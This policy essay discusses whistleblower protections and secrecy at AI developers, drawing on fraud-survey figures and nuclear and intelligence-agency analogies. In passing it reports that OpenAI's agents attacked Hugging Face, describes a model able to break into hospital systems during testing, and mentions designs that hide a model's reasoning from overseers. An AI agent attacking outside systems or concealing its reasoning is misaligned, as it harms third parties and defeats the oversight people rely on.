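Coxon left first, so his employer could no longer dismiss him, though he gave up his unvested equity. He could state researchers' opinions about the risk without sharing a confidential document or saying which law anyone had broken. That made his position much simpler than that of Korbak and Balesni, who wanted to keep their jobs and discuss technical details with outsiders.

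The warning quickly influenced the public debate. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its most advanced work, and Altman agreed. A resignation can attract this kind of attention, but the person who resigns can no longer see what happens inside the company. Outsiders can also dismiss an opinion more easily than a test result, because they can't inspect the evidence behind the opinion.

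Coxon had drawn partly on evidence from another company. He described METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as a moment of alarm and resigned a few days after it appeared. METR could write that report because OpenAI had let it examine the logs, with Korbak as its technical contact.

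## Does tighter secrecy make safety problems harder to report?

After the dismissals of October 2026, Tomek Korbak said that former colleagues at OpenAI had become afraid to raise safety concerns. OpenAI says it dismissed nobody for raising such concerns. Both could be true, because a measure against leaks can discourage warnings even when nobody at the company intends it to.

### How measures against leaks can block a warning

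Compartmentalisation reduces the number of people who could report a safety problem. Suppose each employee who knows about a failed safety test has a 2 percent chance of reporting it to an official, whatever the others do. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 87 percent. If only 10 know, it falls to 18 percent.

These figures are invented, and real colleagues influence one another. Someone may speak up because others share her worry, or stay quiet because she expects somebody else to speak up. The same arithmetic applies to theft. Security staff want compartmentalisation because when fewer people have access, it is less likely that one of them will steal.

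Dividing up information can also leave each employee with too little to report, because some facts are alarming only in combination. A tester may know that a model can break into hospital systems, while an engineer on another team knows that the safeguard against this won't be ready by the release date.

A company can restrict access to a model's weights and still share its safety results widely. RAND's strict limits apply to people who work with the weights. A developer could, for example, let 20 people copy a model and let 500 read its safety results.

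Monitoring makes it easier to identify who reported a safety problem. If ten people opened a test report and its findings reach the attorney general, managers have ten suspects, and the access logs may narrow the list. An employee who collects evidence for a regulator may also trigger alerts meant to catch theft, because she is opening files she rarely needs.

Broad secrecy rules leave staff unsure what they may say. LawAI points out that even a company that doesn't want to stop whistleblowers may write a very broad confidentiality agreement as a precaution. Its staff then have to know which exceptions the law makes, and even specialists can misstate them. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, says that SB 53 bans agreements that would stop employees "from speaking publicly", but the ban covers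 reports to officials and to certain people inside the company. An engineer who relied on the article and called a newspaper could lose her job.

### How a leak can spread the danger

A warning can also spread the problem it describes. Mikita Balesni wanted developers to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. If an employee published the details of such a design to prove that it existed, rivals would learn how to build it, and some might do so if it made their models more capable. If the employee leaked the model's weights, rivals could run the model without having to build it themselves.

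Thieves could also pose as whistleblowers. An engineer caught with thousands of files might claim he was gathering evidence of a danger. A more careful thief might send his manager a minor safety complaint before copying anything, so that if he were later fired, it would look like retaliation.

When an employee says he took files to support a complaint, courts can test the claim by asking how the files relate to the complaint, how many he took and who received them. An employer can also defend a dismissal by proving that it would have dismissed him even if he had not complained. These tests work best when the law limits who may receive a report, because a thief gains little by sending stolen designs to an attorney general.

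### Three positions on who should hear a warning

In practice, OpenAI comes closest to combining strict secrecy with internal reporting channels. Its policy lets staff report to government authorities, but the company controls what outside evaluators see and objects when staff use unapproved routes. An advantage of this approach is that a danger can be assessed by people who already know the confidential information behind it. A safety adviser who knows a model's architecture can judge a warning about it without disclosing anything outside the company, and can stop a release the same day.

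Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. To address this, the company relies on embedded evaluators such as METR.

Internal channels work only if managers act on what they hear and tell outsiders about serious failures. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) argues that OpenAI's record gives little reason to trust it to do this. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. It kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Koch runs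 AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers, but readers can check the order of events.

Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI favour a protected right to report to government officials but not to the public, and Senator Grassley's bill follows the same principle. LawAI describes whistleblower laws as a way for government to gather information. An employee who reports to government doesn't have to persuade the managers whose decision she is questioning, and the company's secrets stay confidential. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress has to pass that bill every year, so the amendment had a better chance of a vote than a separate bill.

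*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) also recommends that the United States protect disclosures to officials but not to the public. It acknowledges that international best practice protects people who go public about a grave and urgent danger, but advises against copying this because no US law has offered that protection. This argument rests on precedent and doesn't address whether such disclosures do more harm than good. Ganz and Koch both contributed to the joint analysis of Grassley's bill that proposed protecting public disclosure as a last resort.

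The "Right to Warn" signatories, including Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted staff to be free to warn the public when other channels fail. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants staff to object loudly, and sometimes to resign and speak out, because he expects events to move too fast for governments to respond. He thinks this works because companies fear that employees will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent.

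Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic partly supports Wiblin's argument. But he revealed no confidential documents, so his case is better evidence for a right to criticise than for a right to reveal secrets.

### Where the positions part

The three camps give different answers to the same practical questions.

| | Internal channels | Officials only | The public as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
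| Who can judge a warning? | Colleagues who know the system | Officials with technical help and no stake in the release | Independent experts and the public, if the others fail |
| How harmful is disclosure? | Every outsider who learns a secret adds to the risk | The risk is small if the recipient is secure | Staff can often describe a danger without the secret details |
| Who can act in time? | The company, which can delay its own release | Officials, if the law gives them the power | Possibly only a company under public pressure |

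The disagreement about harm is partly about different kinds of disclosure. An employee can tell a newspaper that a model helped to break into hospital systems during a test, and leave out how it did so. That is far less risky than publishing the test, which is in turn less risky than releasing the model's weights. A rule could allow only the least risky kind of disclosure, although an employee under pressure may misjudge what an attacker would find useful.

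How quickly officials can act depends on powers that most of them do not yet have. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill with a much harder procedure, according to Wiblin. The secretary would have to persuade a single federal court in Washington that no milder measure would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that limits state powers.

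The best argument for letting the hospital engineer go public is that officials may be unable to stop a release only a week away. The same concern is also a reason to give officials the power to act within a week, which would deal with the danger without alerting attackers to it.

### What fraud cases suggest about tips

Employees' tips are important for detecting fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first exposed 43 percent of them, and internal audit 15 percent.

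Supporters of whistleblower laws often cite this comparison, but many tips come from customers and suppliers. Employees supplied 55 percent of them:

- Frauds found through employees' tips: 43 percent × 55 percent = about 24 percent of all cases
- Frauds found by internal audit: 15 percent

Employees therefore exposed about 1.6 times as many frauds as internal auditors, rather than nearly three times as many. The true ratio may be somewhat higher because some anonymous tips probably came from employees.

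The survey also gives companies that want to stop theft early a reason to keep their monitoring as well as their hotlines. Automated transaction checks and other surveillance each found only a few percent of the frauds, but the typical fraud they caught had lasted six or seven months, compared with twelve months for one uncovered by a tip.

Organisations with a formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud, compared with $150,000 at those without one, and their frauds ended six months sooner. The channel may not explain the whole difference, since organisations that set one up are likely to have other controls as well.

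The survey may be a limited guide to AI companies. It covers only frauds that somebody discovered and an examiner chose to report. More importantly, the employer in these cases is usually the victim and wants to catch the culprit, whereas a safety researcher who says that her company is about to release a dangerous model is accusing the people who would investigate. Only 6 percent of the ACFE cases involved false financial statements, which are a closer comparison because managers may have deceived outsiders.

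*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a 2010 study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, most of which harmed investors. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, journalists 13 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In health care, where the law allows rewards for exposing fraud against the government, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they were fired, left under pressure or lost responsibilities.

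The journalists' share supports those who want the press as a last resort, and the figures from health care suggest that employees often hold back information until the law gives them a reason to share it. But the study could not count the warnings that companies quietly heeded. Fraud also has a legal definition and leaves records that an outsider can check, whereas a warning about an AI model is often a prediction about which competent people may disagree.

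### Nuclear plants and intelligence agencies

The nuclear power industry handles secrets and poses a danger to the public, and the law protects workers who warn of that danger. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act forbids nuclear plant operators and their contractors from punishing workers who report safety violations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own rule against such retaliation and can fine operators that break it. It also bans agreements that would discourage workers from talking to the commission. Workers have these protections even though they must also protect sensitive information about plant security.

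Section 211's protection for nuclear whistleblowers is useful because their reports go to a competent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission employs engineers, stations its own inspectors at every operating plant, and can order a reactor to shut down. The United States has no such regulator for AI, so copying section 211 alone would protect the jobs of AI staff but leave nobody with clear power to fix the problems they report.

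Even a strong regulator can fail. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, objected to the way the plant moved spent fuel. He raised the problem with his employer and then with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspector general concluded in 1995 that the commission had failed to regulate the plant adequately. *Time* magazine put Galatis on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three of the site's reactors had shut down. Other safety problems contributed to the shutdowns, so publicity was not the only cause. The case still illustrates why some people want whistleblowers to be able to go public after officials have had a chance to act.

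The intelligence agencies have the most experience with complaints that contain secrets. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal investigator with some independence from the agency's head. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress, whose members and staff can handle classified material.

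This system almost failed in 2019. On 12 August an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". The intelligence committees learned that the complaint existed only because the inspector general wrote to them himself. They received it in late September, about six weeks after the officer filed it, although the law's two deadlines allow three weeks in total.

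The lesson for AI is that a secure channel needs a second recipient who will notice if the first fails to act on a report. The 1998 law set out a route for reports but did not forbid punishment for using it, so Congress later had to add protection against retaliation. The comparison has limits, because the government owns classified information and can decide which officials see it, whereas an AI developer's secrets belong to the company. A security clearance also shows that an official can keep a secret, but not that they understand a model's architecture.

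Edward Snowden, who gave journalists classified documents about US surveillance in 2013, is the best-known intelligence insider to go to the press. A federal appeals court later held that one of the programmes he exposed went beyond what Congress had authorised, but a House committee said that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with individual privacy. A right to warn the public would need a way to separate the part of a disclosure that exposes wrongdoing from the rest.

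### Reforms that could serve both aims

Reporting technical secrets would be safer if the government had officials who could handle them. LawAI proposes a government office or hotline for AI reports, preferably in an agency that already protects sensitive information about AI. Ganz and Koch say any agency receiving these reports needs fixed deadlines and technical expertise, or quick access to that expertise. They cite the EU's rules, which give authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. That official's office could take on this work, although WLRN mentions only a role in licensing outside assessors.

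An office that held secrets from every developer would attract spies, and a government could use it against a company it disliked. Wiblin describes some Trump administration officials as extremely hostile to Anthropic and expects them to use any discretion to extract concessions. The office's staff could reduce the risk from spies by reading the most sensitive material at the company's premises without taking copies. Letting the developers' employees report to a congressional committee or a state attorney general instead would reduce the political risk, but each extra recipient would need the same security and expertise.

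Confidential advice could help staff before they report anything. AIWI connects insiders with specialised lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants for their defence. Through its Third Opinion service, employees can also help choose independent technical experts and anonymously ask them a question without revealing confidential information.

An expert who can't see the secret details may give the wrong answer, and an employee who reveals them to get a better answer has leaked them. She can often ask about a general case instead, such as whether a certain kind of test result would worry a specialist. If the details are essential, a lawyer is the safer choice, because lawyers have a professional duty of confidentiality and federal trade secret immunity covers disclosures to them, though only for suspected violations of law.

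Written rules on what can be shared with evaluators would directly address the confusion at OpenAI, and Korbak has called for them, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's terms for sharing information with METR partly do this, but a list of forbidden subjects can exclude evidence an evaluator needs, and a company that writes its own list can keep adding to it. According to METR, OpenAI redacted some of the findings from its pilot with METR and Redwood Research.

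Employees are still better off with a rule than having to guess, because they can ask in writing for an exception and keep the answer. Evaluators can also give the company less reason for a long list of restrictions by protecting the information they receive. METR (2026) describes letting only the researchers on an evaluation see an unreleased model's output, and giving each such model an animal codename that staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. These practices do more to prevent accidental leaks than deliberate theft.

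Independent review could settle disputes in which a company says an employee leaked secrets and the employee says the company is punishing them for giving a warning. An outside reviewer would examine the evidence in confidence and decide whether the company had applied its rules evenly. Intelligence staff who allege retaliation can already request a similar review by a panel of inspectors general from other agencies. Ganz and Koch recommend that independent fact-finders investigate reported misconduct under clear deadlines, and a developer could extend the idea to dismissals.

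A company could cut off a suspected leaker's access to its systems at once and keep paying her, with her shares still vesting, until the reviewer reported. It wouldn't have to leave her at work for the weeks the reviewer might spend reading emails. Deciding who chooses the reviewer is harder, because one who depends on the company for future work may hesitate to find against it. A panel that the company and its staff appointed jointly would be more credible.

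Limits on searches of personal devices would protect conversations unrelated to a leak. A developer could promise to state its suspicion in writing before asking to see a phone, to look only at messages with a named person over certain dates, and never to read messages to a lawyer or a government agency. An outside examiner could do the search and pass on only the messages that fit the request.

The Alfozan case is a reason to hesitate, since prosecutors say the recordings of OpenAI's meetings were on his own devices. A company that searches narrowly may miss such evidence, and a written warning gives a guilty employee time to delete it. However, a criminal investigation turned up those recordings, not an employer's request to unlock a phone. When a company suspects a serious theft, it can go to the police, who can ask a judge for a warrant. For lesser suspicions, it can examine its own computers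 and ban phones from the rooms where people work with its most valuable secrets.
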